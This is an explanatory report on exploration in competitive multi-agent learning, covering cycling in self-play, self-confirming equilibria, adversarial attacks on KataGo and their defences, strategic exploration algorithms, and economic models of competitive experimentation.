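Balduzzi and colleagues call a game cyclic if every agent's results average zero over all possible opponents, so an agent that beats one opponent must lose to another. They prove that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic game. The transitive part is the difference between the two agents' ratings, where an agent's rating is its average result. The cyclic part is the remainder.

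In plain rock-paper-scissors every action averages zero, so the game is entirely cyclic. In the four-action game, with all four opponents weighted equally, paper and well each have a rating of 0.25 and rock and scissors each have −0.25. Subtracting the differences in ratings from the original payoffs leaves this cyclic part:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −0.5 | +1 | −0.5 |
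| **Paper** | +0.5 | 0 | −1.5 | +1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | +1.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| **Well** | +0.5 | −1 | +0.5 | 0 |

Every row adds up to zero, so rock and scissors have the same rating, even though equilibrium play uses scissors a third of the time and never uses rock. A designer therefore can't use average results to predict which actions will survive. The ratings also depend on how the designer weights the opponents. With the equilibrium mixture as weights, rock's rating is −1/3 and the other three actions are rated zero.

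Self-play works well on the transitive part. If a new agent beats the previous one, its rating must be higher, so it also does better against every earlier agent. On the cyclic part, beating the previous agent does not imply doing better against earlier ones. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that starts as rock and keeps learning to beat its latest version becomes paper, then scissors, then rock again, so after three wins it is back where it started.

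Balduzzi and colleagues illustrate this with the disc game, in which each agent is a point $(v_1, v_2)$ on a disc and

$$\phi(v, w) = v_1 w_2 - v_2 w_1.$$

The equilibrium is the centre. For an agent training against its own copy, the direction of fastest improvement is $(v_2, -v_1)$, at right angles to the line from the centre to the agent. The agent therefore circles the equilibrium, and with finite steps it spirals outwards, as multiplicative weights does.

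They then compared self-play with three methods that train new agents against a mixture of stored ones. The two test games were Colonel Blotto, in which players divide ten coins among three areas and the higher bid wins each area, and differentiable Lotto, a smoother variant. Self-play's final agent did worst in both games, and a rectified method, which trains agents against opponents they already beat or tie, did best.

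Cycling is still a concern in recent work on neural networks. Karthikeyan and Pant write that self-play can enter persistent cycles in games like rock-paper-scissors, and that policies often overfit to recent opponents and neglect earlier ones. Their system combines fictitious play with diffusion models, which can represent several ways of acting. In simulated racing and other competitive tasks, they report success rates 30 times higher on average than standard reinforcement-learning baselines. This supports training against averages, but it is weaker evidence about how often ordinary self-play cycles because, as they note, progress can also stall when a network gets stuck in a local optimum or cannot represent a good strategy.

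### Why cycling is not exploring

Over a long run of rock-paper-scissors, a cycling agent plays every action many times. A designer who counted visits over the whole of training could find $\bar H$ close to 1 and conclude that the agent was exploring. The four-action game shows why that would be a mistake. Well's only advantage over rock is an extra point against rock and well, so if $q$ is the opponent's mixture, each multiplicative-weights update changes the ratio of rock to well by

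$$\frac{\pi'(\text{rock})}{\pi'(\text{well})} = e^{-\eta\,[q(\text{rock}) + q(\text{well})]}\;\frac{\pi(\text{rock})}{\pi(\text{well})}.$$

The ratio of rock's share to well's can only fall. If the opponent plays rock or well in a third of rounds on average, 1,000 rounds at a step size of 0.1 shrink the ratio by a factor of about 300 trillion. Paper, scissors and well can each become rare and then recover as play cycles, but rock's share keeps shrinking relative to well's, so rock goes unplayed in the cycle as it does at equilibrium. Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove more generally that, with small steps, actions that no equilibrium uses die out in a two-player zero-sum game, and play then wanders indefinitely among the rest.

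Coverage of strategies is limited too. When the equilibrium is fully mixed, each small-step orbit keeps a fixed distance from it, in a sense that generalises the constant product of shares, so the learner never visits mixtures nearer or further away. It also repeatedly returns close to mixtures it has already visited.

An exploring agent tries an action to learn about it, and has less reason to try it again as it learns. A cycling agent returns to paper because the opponent is playing rock, and does so as readily on the hundredth loop as on the first. Multiplicative weights has no term for how often the agent has tried an action or how uncertain its payoff is.

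Cycling can still produce some coverage by accident. An agent that best-responds only to its latest copy may even play rock in the four-action game, because rock and well both beat scissors and the agent has to break the tie. Shi and colleagues note that cycles sometimes preserve diversity in evolving populations by preventing one strategy from taking over too early. In a game with many strategies, the learner may also pass through many that the designer has not seen before. When Balduzzi and colleagues counted every agent that self-play had produced instead of only the final one, self-play still ranked last in Lotto, though by a smaller margin, but it slightly outperformed two of the three rival methods in Blotto. The designer gets that benefit only by saving the earlier agents, because the learner may lose their abilities as it changes.

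## What does settled play leave unseen, and does it matter?

A round of rock-paper-scissors ends after one choice, so an agent that never plays rock misses only the results of playing rock. In chess, Go or poker, an agent that never makes a particular move also never sees the positions that would have followed it. Whether this matters depends partly on which player could bring about those positions.

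### On and off the path

In game theory, the path of play is the set of positions that play reaches with positive probability. All other positions are off the path. A game in which two players alternate for four moves, with ten options at every move, has 10,000 possible endings. If neither player randomises, a settled pair of strategies reaches the same ending every time.

The opponent has two moves with ten options each, so it can reach 100 endings against the first player's fixed strategy. The other 9,900 can occur only if the first player departs from that strategy. In a zero-sum game, a Nash equilibrium requires that the opponent get no more than the value of the game in any of the 100 reachable endings, but it places no requirement on the payoffs in the other 9,900. This is because the definition compares the opponent's strategy with every alternative while keeping the first player's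 strategy fixed.

A learner that has settled in self-play collects data on only one ending. It no longer visits the other 99, which is a risk because an opponent could reach them.

### Self-confirming equilibrium

A game with two moves shows how a mistake can survive where settled play doesn't reach. The first player can stop, which gives both players 0, or continue. If the first player continues, the second player goes left, which gives the first player −1, or right, which gives the first player 1. The game is zero-sum, so the second player should go left and the first player should stop.

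Suppose that the second player would in fact go right, having never had to make the choice. The first player believes that the second would go left three times in four. Continuing then seems to be worth

$$0.75 \times (-1) + 0.25 \times 1 = -0.5,$$

so the first player stops. The second player earns 0 whatever it would have done, and has no reason to revise its plan. Neither player ever sees anything that contradicts its beliefs, and the mistake can last forever.

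*Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) named this situation. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to its beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct along the path of play but may be wrong elsewhere. A Nash equilibrium also requires correct beliefs off the path. The strategies in the example don't meet that requirement, because the first player would gain 1 by continuing. The second player's exploitability is 1, the maximum in this game, although that player has never lost.

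Match results wouldn't reveal the problem. *Learning and Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) explains that in two-player games, a self-confirming equilibrium with a single belief for each player leads to the same outcomes as some Nash equilibrium. Here the first player stops and both earn 0, just as they would if the second player had the right plan. The flaw doesn't lower the second player's payoff until a new opponent continues.

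With three players, play can settle on an outcome that no Nash equilibrium allows. Fudenberg and Levine describe a game in which players 1 and 2 each earn 1 point unless one of them passes the decision to player 3. Player 3 doesn't know who passed it, and must give 3 points to one of them and nothing to the other. Player 1 doesn't pass because it thinks player 3 would favour player 2, and player 2 doesn't pass because it thinks player 3 would favour player 1. But each is right not to pass only if player 3 would favour that player at most a third of the time. The two probabilities must add up to 1, so at least one player would gain by passing and never finds out.

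These models often assume that players know the payoff of each ending. *Superstition and Rational Learning*, a later paper on the same theory, rules out bad choices at the final move for this reason. A second player who knew the payoffs would go left. But a reinforcement learner learns payoffs only from play, so its estimates for left and right stay at their starting values, or drift as a neural network adjusts to other positions.

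### How much experimentation is enough?

A selfish player may still test its beliefs if it expects to play for long enough. Suppose that the first player thinks there is a 25% chance that all opponents would go right and a 75% chance that they would all go left. Continuing once costs an average of 0.5, but there is one chance in four of discovering a gain of 1 in every later game. If the player values each game at $\delta$ times the one before it, the test is worthwhile when

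$$0.25 \times \frac{\delta}{1-\delta} > 0.5,$$

which means $\delta$ must exceed 2/3. At $\delta = 0.9$ the expected later gain is 2.25, more than four times the cost. At $\delta = 0.5$ it is only 0.25, and the player stops without ever checking.

The same reasoning underlies the companion result in *Steady State Learning and Nash Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993). Its players live for a limited time and meet random opponents, and each sees only the moves in its own games. Newcomers keep replacing old players, so learning never stops. If players live long and are very patient, the population's actions come close to those of a Nash equilibrium.

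Even patient players leave some beliefs untested. *Superstition and Rational Learning* (2003) illustrates this with a law from the Code of Hammurabi that required an accused person to leap into the river. The accuser took the house of an accused who drowned, but was put to death if the accused survived. The law deters false accusations only if people believe that the river spares the innocent.

Some invented numbers show why the belief can last. Suppose a crime or a false accusation brings a benefit of 1, death brings a loss of 10, and the river drowns half of those who enter it, guilty or not. A criminal who is truthfully accused averages 1 − 5 = −4, so committing a crime is worse than not committing one. After a crime, a truthful accuser averages −5. The accuser expects −9 from naming an innocent person, who they think is sure to survive, but the true average is −4, so lying would be better.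 An accuser could discover this only by experimenting, but accusers act only after a crime, and crimes are so rare that the knowledge would be used too seldom to justify the experiment. By contrast, a belief that lightning strikes criminals wouldn't last among patient people, because anyone could test it by committing a crime. The paper concludes that false beliefs two or more steps off the path can survive where false beliefs one step off it would not.

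Random exploration has a similar weakness if it fades. Suppose each player experiments with probability $1/t$ in round $t$. A player on the path makes about 14 experiments in the first million rounds, and the total grows without limit. A player who moves only after somebody else has experimented will experiment in round $t$ with probability $1/t^2$. As Fudenberg and Levine point out, these probabilities have a finite sum, about 1.6, so even an endless run yields fewer than two such experiments on average. Ordinary reinforcement learners also don't weigh the value of information for later games as the patient players do, unless the designer builds that in.

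### Adversaries against Go programs

Research on Go shows how damaging an untested position can be. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing itself, and it chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move.

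Wang and colleagues froze a copy of KataGo and trained a second program solely to beat it. This adversary could query KataGo's network during its search but could not access the weights. It began with a random network, partly to encourage exploration, and faced stronger versions of KataGo as it improved.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against this patched version.

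They repeated the attack and got a different adversary, which leads KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which they estimate KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At ten million visits, which take over an hour a move on good consumer hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning was typically 99% for most of the game, and often fell only one move before the capture.

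The adversary is poor at Go in general, and human amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, a strong player, learned the adversary's strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

KataGo only approximates an equilibrium, so these results aren't evidence against equilibrium play itself. If players alternate colours, an equilibrium strategy can't lose on average to any opponent. With a win counted as +1 and a loss as −1, the adversary's 97.3% win rate gives it an average score of about 0.95 a game. KataGo's exploitability at that setting is then at least about 0.95 out of a possible 1, assuming the adversary played each colour equally often. Wang and colleagues note that idealised forms of self-play converge to an unexploitable equilibrium, but KataGo's training produced a very strong player without reaching one.

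The evidence that self-play had neglected these rings is indirect. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the trap had already begun. The same adversary won none of 50 games against a network from May 2023, even when that network used only 32 visits. A little data on the right positions was enough to stop that attack, which suggests that KataGo had lacked such data. But after further training, the adversary won 47% of games against the same network using 4,096 visits, still by capturing a ring.

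### What the defences achieved

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own continued training from trap positions. The second was nine rounds in which an adversary searched for an attack and KataGo then trained against it. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional neural network with a vision transformer, in case the original design had trouble recognising large rings.

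They then trained new adversaries against each defended program:

| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trap positions, December 2023 | Repeated gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Trap positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Trap positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
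| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. After nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries in the series when it used a moderate amount of search. The separately trained adversary, which won 81% of games at 512 visits, won only 4% at 4,096. But that adversary's training used less than 5% as much computing power as the defender's. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing power, and they think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might work. Their own collection was limited because finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as the defensive training.

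They suggest self-play as a likely remaining cause, since a different network had the same weakness. An opponent with the same strength and reasoning may discourage exploration, leaving the program with a method of judging groups of stones that works in ordinary games but fails on rings. This is a conjecture, because none of the three experiments replaced self-play, and the paper says elsewhere that the fault may lie in deep learning more generally.

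The results also show that visiting a kind of position doesn't guarantee that the learner draws a general rule from it. The defended programs had trained on many rings and still lost to variants that people find no harder to handle. A designer who treated "positions with a ring" as one cell would have recorded that cell as covered. To teach the general rule, the designer may need examples that differ in ways nobody has thought to list.

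More recent work treats the weakness as unsolved. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) cites the result against KataGo and presents MADRID, a method that searches directly for settings in which a trained policy goes wrong and keeps a varied collection of them. This takes less compute because it doesn't require training an adversary. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) attacks self-play agents by removing some of their actions. Across five algorithms, including a neural version of fictitious play, the agents were brittle when an adversary chose which actions to remove. In variants of Leduc poker, the adversary's advantage over random removal grew from 2.2 times in a game with 50 states to 4.8 times in one with 5,531. Extended training didn't restore the agents' performance. These games are tiny next to Go, but the trend gives no reason to expect agents in larger games to be less vulnerable.

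### Why most unvisited positions are harmless

A designer could conclude from Go that competing agents should explore everything. In most games this would be a great waste. Return to the game with 10,000 endings, and suppose somebody proposes a pair of strategies as an equilibrium. To confirm it, we need the 100 endings that an opponent can reach against the first player's strategy and the 100 that an opponent can reach against the second's. The two sets share the ending on the path, so 199 endings are enough, and about 98% of the game can stay unseen without making either player exploitable. (Finding the right pair of strategies usually takes more work than checking it.)

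*Strategically Efficient Exploration in Competitive Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* applies this idea to learning. In a standard approach to exploration, called optimism, the agent assumes that an untried option is as good as the evidence permits. This works well for a single agent, because either the option is good or the agent soon finds out that it isn't. Two optimistic rivals each assume the best for themselves, so they behave as though both could win. They cooperate to reach unknown states that neither would let a real opponent reach.

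The paper's decoy task game illustrates the problem. The first player chooses one of several tasks, each of which it can learn to complete with enough practice. It wins if it completes the task and loses if it fails. The second player cannot intervene in one task, the target, but can immediately end any of the others, the decoys, in a tie. A sensible second player would always end a decoy that the first player knows how to complete, so learning to complete one gains the first player nothing.

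To say which exploration is worthwhile, the paper asks what the learner still considers possible. Let $C_k$ be the set of games that fit everything it has observed before episode $k$, and let $V_G(\mu,\nu)$ be the first player's expected reward in game $G$ when the players use strategies $\mu$ and $\nu$. The first player's exploration strategy $\mu_k$ is strategically efficient if some game $G$ in $C_k$ satisfies

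$$\min_{\nu} V_G(\mu_k,\nu) \;\ge\; \max_{\mu}\,\min_{\nu} V_G(\mu,\nu).$$

The strategy must offer the best available guarantee, and so could be part of an equilibrium, in at least one game that the learner hasn't ruled out. The second player's strategy must pass the same test with the roles reversed. Practising a decoy fails this test once the learner has mastered the target, because the learner can then guarantee a win at the target, while a decoy guarantees at most a tie in every remaining game.

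The change to the algorithm is small. An existing method, Optimistic ULCB, keeps an upper bound $U$ and a lower bound $L$ on what the first player could earn from each pair of actions. The first player acts as though its payoff were $U$, and the second acts as though the first player's payoff were $L$. If a loss is worth 0, a tie 1/2 and a win 1, an untried decoy has $U = 1$ and $L = 0$. The first player therefore chooses the decoy as though it would win, and the second player allows this as though the first player would lose.

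In the new version, Strategic ULCB, the first player plans against an opponent who also believes $U$. Such an opponent would expect the attempt to succeed and would end the game, so the decoy is worth only 1/2. The target is still valued at 1, so the first player goes there instead. The second player does the same with $L$. Strategic ULCB keeps separate strategies for use after training, because the exploring strategies may stay exploitable indefinitely. It also values each position against the strongest opponent it has found so far.

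Every task was a 20-by-20 grid in which the player reached the goal only by moving right 19 times in a row. A player choosing left or right with equal probability would do this about once in 524,000 attempts. The researchers ran games with 10, 30 and 50 decoys and measured NashConv during training. The experience that the optimistic methods needed to solve the game grew roughly in proportion to the number of decoys. Strategic ULCB and a simpler relative that builds no model of the game took only slightly longer with more decoys, just enough to establish that each one was irrelevant. Both did much better with 50 decoys than the optimistic methods did with 10.

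Decoy games are built to favour this approach, but the new methods also performed better in random games of five or six moves that contained no deliberate decoys. Strategic ULCB still has a worst-case guarantee comparable to that of the method it replaces, as the paper proves that its average NashConv over $K$ episodes shrinks at least in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$. The proof of strategic efficiency covers only games without chance events, and all the experiments used small games in which both players see everything.

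This argument doesn't apply to KataGo's weakness, however. Play reaches a decoy only if both players choose moves that lead there, whereas the adversary led KataGo into rings while KataGo followed its usual strategy. Those positions are like the 100 endings that an opponent can reach, rather than the 9,900 that it can't, so a strategically efficient learner would have had to deal with them. Go has about $10^{172}$ possible states, and nobody can work out in advance which neglected positions an opponent could reach. That is a practical reason to cover more than the theory requires.

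### Which purposes need coverage?

An unexploitable player is enough if the game is two-player and zero-sum, the rules won't change, and the designer only wants to ensure that no opponent can win more than the value of the game. For example, practising decoys would only delay a poker program preparing for a match against unknown professionals.

Testing is different, since a tester wants a list of faults rather than one way to win. KataGo had at least two serious weaknesses, but the first adversary won so often through early passes that it had almost no incentive to find the second, which involved rings of stones. Language models trained to attack other models also tend to repeat what already works.

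Coverage also matters against weak or human opponents. In the four-action game, an equilibrium player only draws on average with an opponent who always plays scissors, while a player that had learned to recognise such opponents would win every round. A player can also miss gains in games with several moves. Suppose the second player in the two-move game has a third option that makes the first player lose only 0.2. That loss is enough to make the first player stop, so a plan to use this option passes the Nash test. But whenever an opponent continues by mistake, the second player wins 0.8 less with this option than by going left. The designer therefore needs the agent to meet many kinds of opponent and the positions that their mistakes lead to. People also use KataGo to analyse their own games, which can contain positions that two copies of KataGo would never produce.

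A rule change can make a neglected action essential. If the well action is removed from the four-action game, an equilibrium player that divides well's share equally between the other two actions it uses will play paper and scissors half the time each. An opponent can then win 0.5 a round on average by always choosing scissors. The best remedy is to play rock a third of the time, but the agent has had no reason to keep using rock. Covering all the actions during the original training would at least have given it some experience of rock.

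A designer who may want to reuse an agent's skills has a reason to want it to learn even the decoy tasks. An agent that efficiently solves the game with 50 decoys has learned one of 51 tasks. If the designer later needs it to complete another, it must learn that task almost from scratch, because in these experiments practice on one task didn't help with the rest.

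## Do rivals explore less than a designer would want?

Rivals can explore less or more than a designer would want, depending on whether they have to share what they find and whether they can learn from each other's attempts. Researchers study this by treating the amount each rival explores as its strategy.

### Two foragers on a line

In the model in *Competitive exploration in structured environments*, two learners start at one end of a line of sites numbered from 0 to $d$. Site 0 gives a reward of 1 per step, and both learners know about it. Site $d$ gives a larger reward $R$, but a learner finds this out only by getting there. The sites in between give no reward. The rewards never run out, but two learners at the same site split its reward.

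Each learner is epsilon-greedy, with an exploration rate $\varepsilon$ that it chooses at the start and never changes. At each step, it moves to a random neighbouring site with probability $\varepsilon$. Otherwise it heads for the best reward it has found so far, or stays there if it has already arrived. A high rate helps it find the distant reward sooner but also makes it leave that reward more often afterwards. The learners discount later rewards, so in the main example only about the next 5,000 steps matter.

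A learner that explores a little does worse than one that doesn't explore at all, because it gives up some of the near reward and almost never finds the distant one in time. Under the model's movement rules, a learner with an exploration rate of 0.05 takes about 1.3 million steps on average to reach a reward four sites away, compared with about 1,370 steps at a rate of 0.28. A lone learner's payoff therefore typically has two peaks, one at zero exploration and one at a moderate rate. If the distant reward becomes less valuable, the moderate peak eventually falls below the peak at zero, and the best rate jumps to zero.

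A rival's exploration can have the same effect. Suppose $R$ is 2.1 and the distance is 4. If the rival never leaves site 0, the learner benefits from exploring, because it would have the distant reward to itself and gives up only half of the near one. As the rival explores more, it spends more time at the distant site, where the two would have to share, and leaves the near reward to the learner. When the rival's exploration rate rises from 0.27 to 0.31, the learner's best response jumps from moderate exploration to none. If the rival explores so much that it keeps leaving the distant reward, exploring becomes the best response again.

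### Too much exploration and too little

The game can have three kinds of equilibrium: both learners explore, both stay at site 0, or one explores while the other stays. With $R = 2.1$ and a distance of 4, both exploring is an equilibrium, and so is one exploring while the other stays. Both staying is not an equilibrium, but it is locally stable, meaning neither learner gains by slightly changing its rate. The table also includes a version with a signal, explained below. The coverage figures are calculated from the movement rules, with the five sites as cells and later steps discounted as in the payoffs.

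| Outcome | Exploration rates | Joint payoff | $\bar H$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stay | 0 and 0 | 5,000 | 0 |
| One explores | 0.30 and 0 | 11,082 | 0.68 |
| Both explore | 0.28 and 0.28 | 9,357 | 0.75 |
| Both explore until one signals | 0.36 each, then 0 for the other | 11,362 | 0.72 |

When one learner explores and the other stays, the pair collects the near reward on every step and never has to split the distant one. If both explore, the near reward often goes uncollected, and together they earn only 84% as much. Yet learners that adjust their exploration rates in small steps end up both exploring from 83% of starting points.

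Both learners would earn more at the better equilibrium, but neither can reach it alone. When both explore, each earns about 4,680. A learner that stopped exploring while its rival continued at a rate of 0.28 would earn about 4,610. Stopping increases a learner's earnings only if the rival also explores slightly more, because the rival then spends less time sharing the near reward. If the rival explores at a rate of 0.30, the learner that stopped earns about 4,690 and the rival earns about 6,390.

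Exploration of 0.28 each is too much to maximize joint payoff, but it gives the most even coverage in the table. A designer who wants coverage but judges outcomes by joint payoff would choose the wrong one.

Equilibrium can also bring too little exploration. Let $\beta(\varepsilon)$ be the discounted number of steps that an exploring learner spends at the distant site, and $L(\varepsilon)$ the number it spends away from site 0. Compared with staying, exploring changes its payoff by

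$$R\,\beta(\varepsilon) - L(\varepsilon) \;\text{ if it is alone,} \qquad R\,\beta(\varepsilon) - \tfrac{1}{2}L(\varepsilon) \;\text{ beside a rival that stays.}$$

Let $R^*$ be the value of the reward ratio $R$ above which a lone learner would begin to explore. If its rival stays, a learner gains by exploring once $R$ exceeds $R^*/2$, because it was sharing the near reward and gives up only half of it by leaving. Both staying is therefore an equilibrium exactly when $R \le R^*/2$. In that case the pair would earn more if one of them explored, since the other would still collect the near reward, but the explorer would earn less than by staying.

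For ratios between $R^*/2$ and $R^*$, competition increases exploration. A lone learner would stay at site 0, but at equilibrium two learners can't both stay there, because one would gain by leaving. Learners at the same site split its reward, which drives them apart here, and a designer can deliberately use payoff rules like this one.

The paper checked distances from 2 to 30 and reward ratios from 2.1 to 20. With a horizon of about 5,000 steps, 27% of the combinations had an equilibrium with a lower joint payoff than some other stable outcome. The share was 48% with 1,000 steps and 15% with 100,000. Moving to the better outcome would usually make one of the learners worse off, so self-interest alone wouldn't lead them to it. In a similar sweep, however, about nine in ten of the equilibria in which both learners explored had the highest joint payoff of any stable outcome.

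### What a signal changes

In the signalling version, a learner that reaches the distant reward alerts the other, which can then change its exploration rate. In the example above, this leaves only one equilibrium, in which both learners explore at a rate of 0.36 until one finds the distant reward, and the other then stops exploring and keeps the near reward. The joint payoff is 11,362, which is 21% more than the 9,357 at the worst equilibrium without a signal, and more than any pair of fixed rates can achieve without one.

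The signal works because it arrives just when a second explorer stops being useful to the pair. It can't help if both learners stay at site 0, because neither reaches the distant reward to send the signal. When both explore too much, it still often fails. It removed between 8% and 29% of the cases in which only the joint payoff would improve, depending on the horizon. It did better when both learners stood to gain, removing 16 of 23 such cases across the three horizons.

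A designer who wants coverage may not want the signal, because it stops one learner from exploring. In the example, coverage is slightly less even with the signal than when both learners keep exploring, although the higher starting rate makes up for part of the loss.

### Free-riding on other people's experiments

Apart from the signal, the foragers learn nothing about the distant site from each other, but in many real settings rivals can see each other's results. In *Strategic Experimentation*, Bolton and Harris (1999) studied players who face the same choice between a familiar option and an uncertain one and can learn from each other's trials. Information is then a public good, because everyone benefits from a trial but only the player who runs it risks earning less than the familiar option would give. So each player is tempted to wait for the others to try the uncertain option.

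Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005) worked out a simpler version in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*. The safe option pays a steady $s$. The risky option is either good for everyone, paying an average of $g > s$ in occasional lump sums, or bad for everyone, paying nothing. One of their examples is a new drug that health authorities in several places could try. The first success proves that the drug works. Until then, each unsuccessful trial makes all the authorities more pessimistic.

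If $N$ players cooperate, they should keep trying the risky option until the probability that it is good falls to

$$p_N^* = \frac{\mu s}{(\mu + N)(g - s) + \mu s},$$

where $\mu$ is the discount rate divided by the rate at which a good option produces successes. With $s = 1$, $g = 2$ and $\mu = 1$, one player alone gives up at a probability of 1/3, whereas ten cooperating players continue down to 1/12. When one success helps ten players, longer odds are worth accepting.

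Selfish players experiment less than cooperating ones. Keller and colleagues show that in the symmetric equilibrium, however many players there are, they give up at the same probability that the risky option is good as a lone player would. A designer therefore gets no more total experimentation by adding players. In this model, the chance of missing a good option equals the final odds that it is good divided by the starting odds. If players start at even odds and the risky option is good, ten selfish players miss it half the time, while ten cooperating players miss it only one time in eleven.

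In equilibria where the players swap the roles of experimenter and free-rider a limited number of times, they still learn no more in total, but they learn faster if they share the work more evenly. If they keep swapping indefinitely, contributing less each time, they can learn nearly as much as cooperating players would, though still too slowly.

Bolton and Harris also found an effect in the opposite direction. A player may experiment more now if doing so will lead others to experiment sooner, since the player will benefit from their results. This encouragement effect disappears in the drug example because a single success reveals everything the others could usefully discover. Li (2021), in *Strategic Exploration for Innovation*, finds a stronger form of encouragement among innovators. Shared knowledge speeds up further discoveries, and the prospect of those discoveries makes exploring more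 attractive, which can substantially reduce free-riding.

### Making the same games zero-sum

The foraging and experimentation games aren't zero-sum, because the players' total payoff depends on what they do. A short calculation with each model shows that the results change if each player's payoff is instead its own reward minus its rival's.

In the foraging game without a signal, meeting at a site costs both learners the same amount, half of what the site pays. That cost cancels when we subtract one payoff from the other. If $\pi(\varepsilon)$ is what a lone learner would earn at rate $\varepsilon$, the difference is

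$$u_1 - u_2 = \pi(\varepsilon_1) - \pi(\varepsilon_2).$$

Each learner's best exploration rate is now the one it would choose alone, whatever its rival does. With $R = 2.1$ and a distance of 4, both explore at about 0.28. But both learners staying at the near site is now an equilibrium for ratios up to $R^*$, twice the previous limit. Between the two limits, a learner no longer gains by leaving the crowded site, because its rival would then get the whole near reward, which now lowers the learner's own payoff.

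Strict competition does more harm when discoveries are public. If two players in the drug example always hold the same beliefs, their situations are identical at every moment, so the remaining zero-sum game always has a value of 0. Nothing they learn can change that, so neither will give up any current reward to learn more. They stop using the risky option once its expected payoff falls below that of the safe one, which happens at a probability of 1/2 in the example, whereas a lone player would continue until the probability fell to 1/3. This result depends on rivals seeing everything, because a player that could keep a success secret might profit from it before the other caught up.

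Here, strict competition reduces exploration below what a lone agent would choose when the explorer takes a loss to get information that its rival can use equally well. Competition doesn't always have this effect.

### Firms that lose users when they explore

A firm that experiments on its own users has a further problem, because users who get a worse service can leave. *Competing Bandits* (Aridor, Mansour and colleagues, 2020) models two firms that each have to learn which of several versions of a service works best. Users arrive one at a time and pick a firm. Each firm commits to a learning algorithm in advance, sees only its own users' results and wants as many users as possible. The number of users is fixed, so the firms' contest is equivalent to a zero-sum game, although the users' total benefit can vary.

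In the theoretical version, users know both algorithms and choose the firm with the higher expected quality. The only equilibrium is for both firms to use the greedy algorithm, which always offers the version that currently looks best. Suppose one firm is greedy and the other is about to make its first deliberate experiment. The experiment would lower the expected quality for the next user, who therefore goes to the greedy firm. The other firm gets no new data and can't improve, while the greedy firm's expected quality never falls. Every later user chooses the greedy firm too, so the other firm never benefits from experimenting.

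The firms behave differently if a small fraction of users choose at random, because these users keep supplying data to a firm that is temporarily behind. If one algorithm is sufficiently better than the other in the long run, its firm eventually wins all the users who compare quality. Even so, firms may not choose the best learner. Aridor and colleagues prove that a firm can beat any non-greedy algorithm whose expected quality never falls by copying it and mixing in some greedy choices, even though the copy may learn more slowly.

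Their simulations used a different rule, in which users compare the average result of each firm's last 100 users. Each run had ten versions of the service and 2,000 users, and each firm served some practice users before the competition began. The exploring firm competed against a greedy firm and used Thompson sampling, which tries each version about as often as that version is likely to be best under the firm's current estimates. When very good and very bad versions were common, the exploring firm won only 31% of users after 20 practice users but 72% after 250. In at least half of these runs with 20 practice users, all 2,000 users ended up at the same firm. But when one version succeeded 70% of the time and the other nine succeeded 50% of the time, the exploring firm won 68% after only 20 practice users, because no version was bad enough for exploration to hurt its results much.

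A head start also gave firms a reason to explore. In the setting with very good and very bad versions, a firm that had the market to itself for 200 users later kept 88% of users against a greedy newcomer if it used Thompson sampling, and 70% if it was greedy too. This suggests that a designer who trains competing agents could give each one some practice that doesn't count towards its results. But too much protection would remove the competitive reason to learn. If every user chose at random, for example, a firm's market share would no longer depend on its quality.

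## Does a curiosity bonus keep competitors exploring?

A curiosity bonus keeps competitors exploring only while it exceeds the reward they give up by exploring, and most such bonuses shrink as the agents learn. If both players in a zero-sum game receive a bonus, their payoffs also no longer add up to zero, and they may do better by prolonging the game than by winning it.

### Ways to measure novelty

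The count-based bonus described earlier, $\beta/\sqrt{N}$, works only if the agent can recognise a state it has visited before. This is easy with four actions. *PIMAEX* (Kölle, Tochtermann and colleagues, 2025) points out that larger spaces require approximations such as hash functions, which can give similar states the same label. The choice of labels then determines which states count as new.

Another approach trains a model to predict what the agent will observe next, and pays the agent for the model's mistakes. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, compute the bonus as

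$$r_t = \lVert f(x_t, a_t) - \phi(x_{t+1}) \rVert^2.$$

Here $\phi$ converts the next observation $x_{t+1}$ into a list of features, and $f$ is the model's prediction of those features from the current observation $x_t$ and action $a_t$. The model trains on the agent's experience, so it becomes accurate where the agent has spent time, and the bonus falls there.

But if outcomes are random, the bonus never falls to zero. Burda and colleagues showed this by putting a television in a maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel at random. The agent then took much longer to learn to reach the goal.

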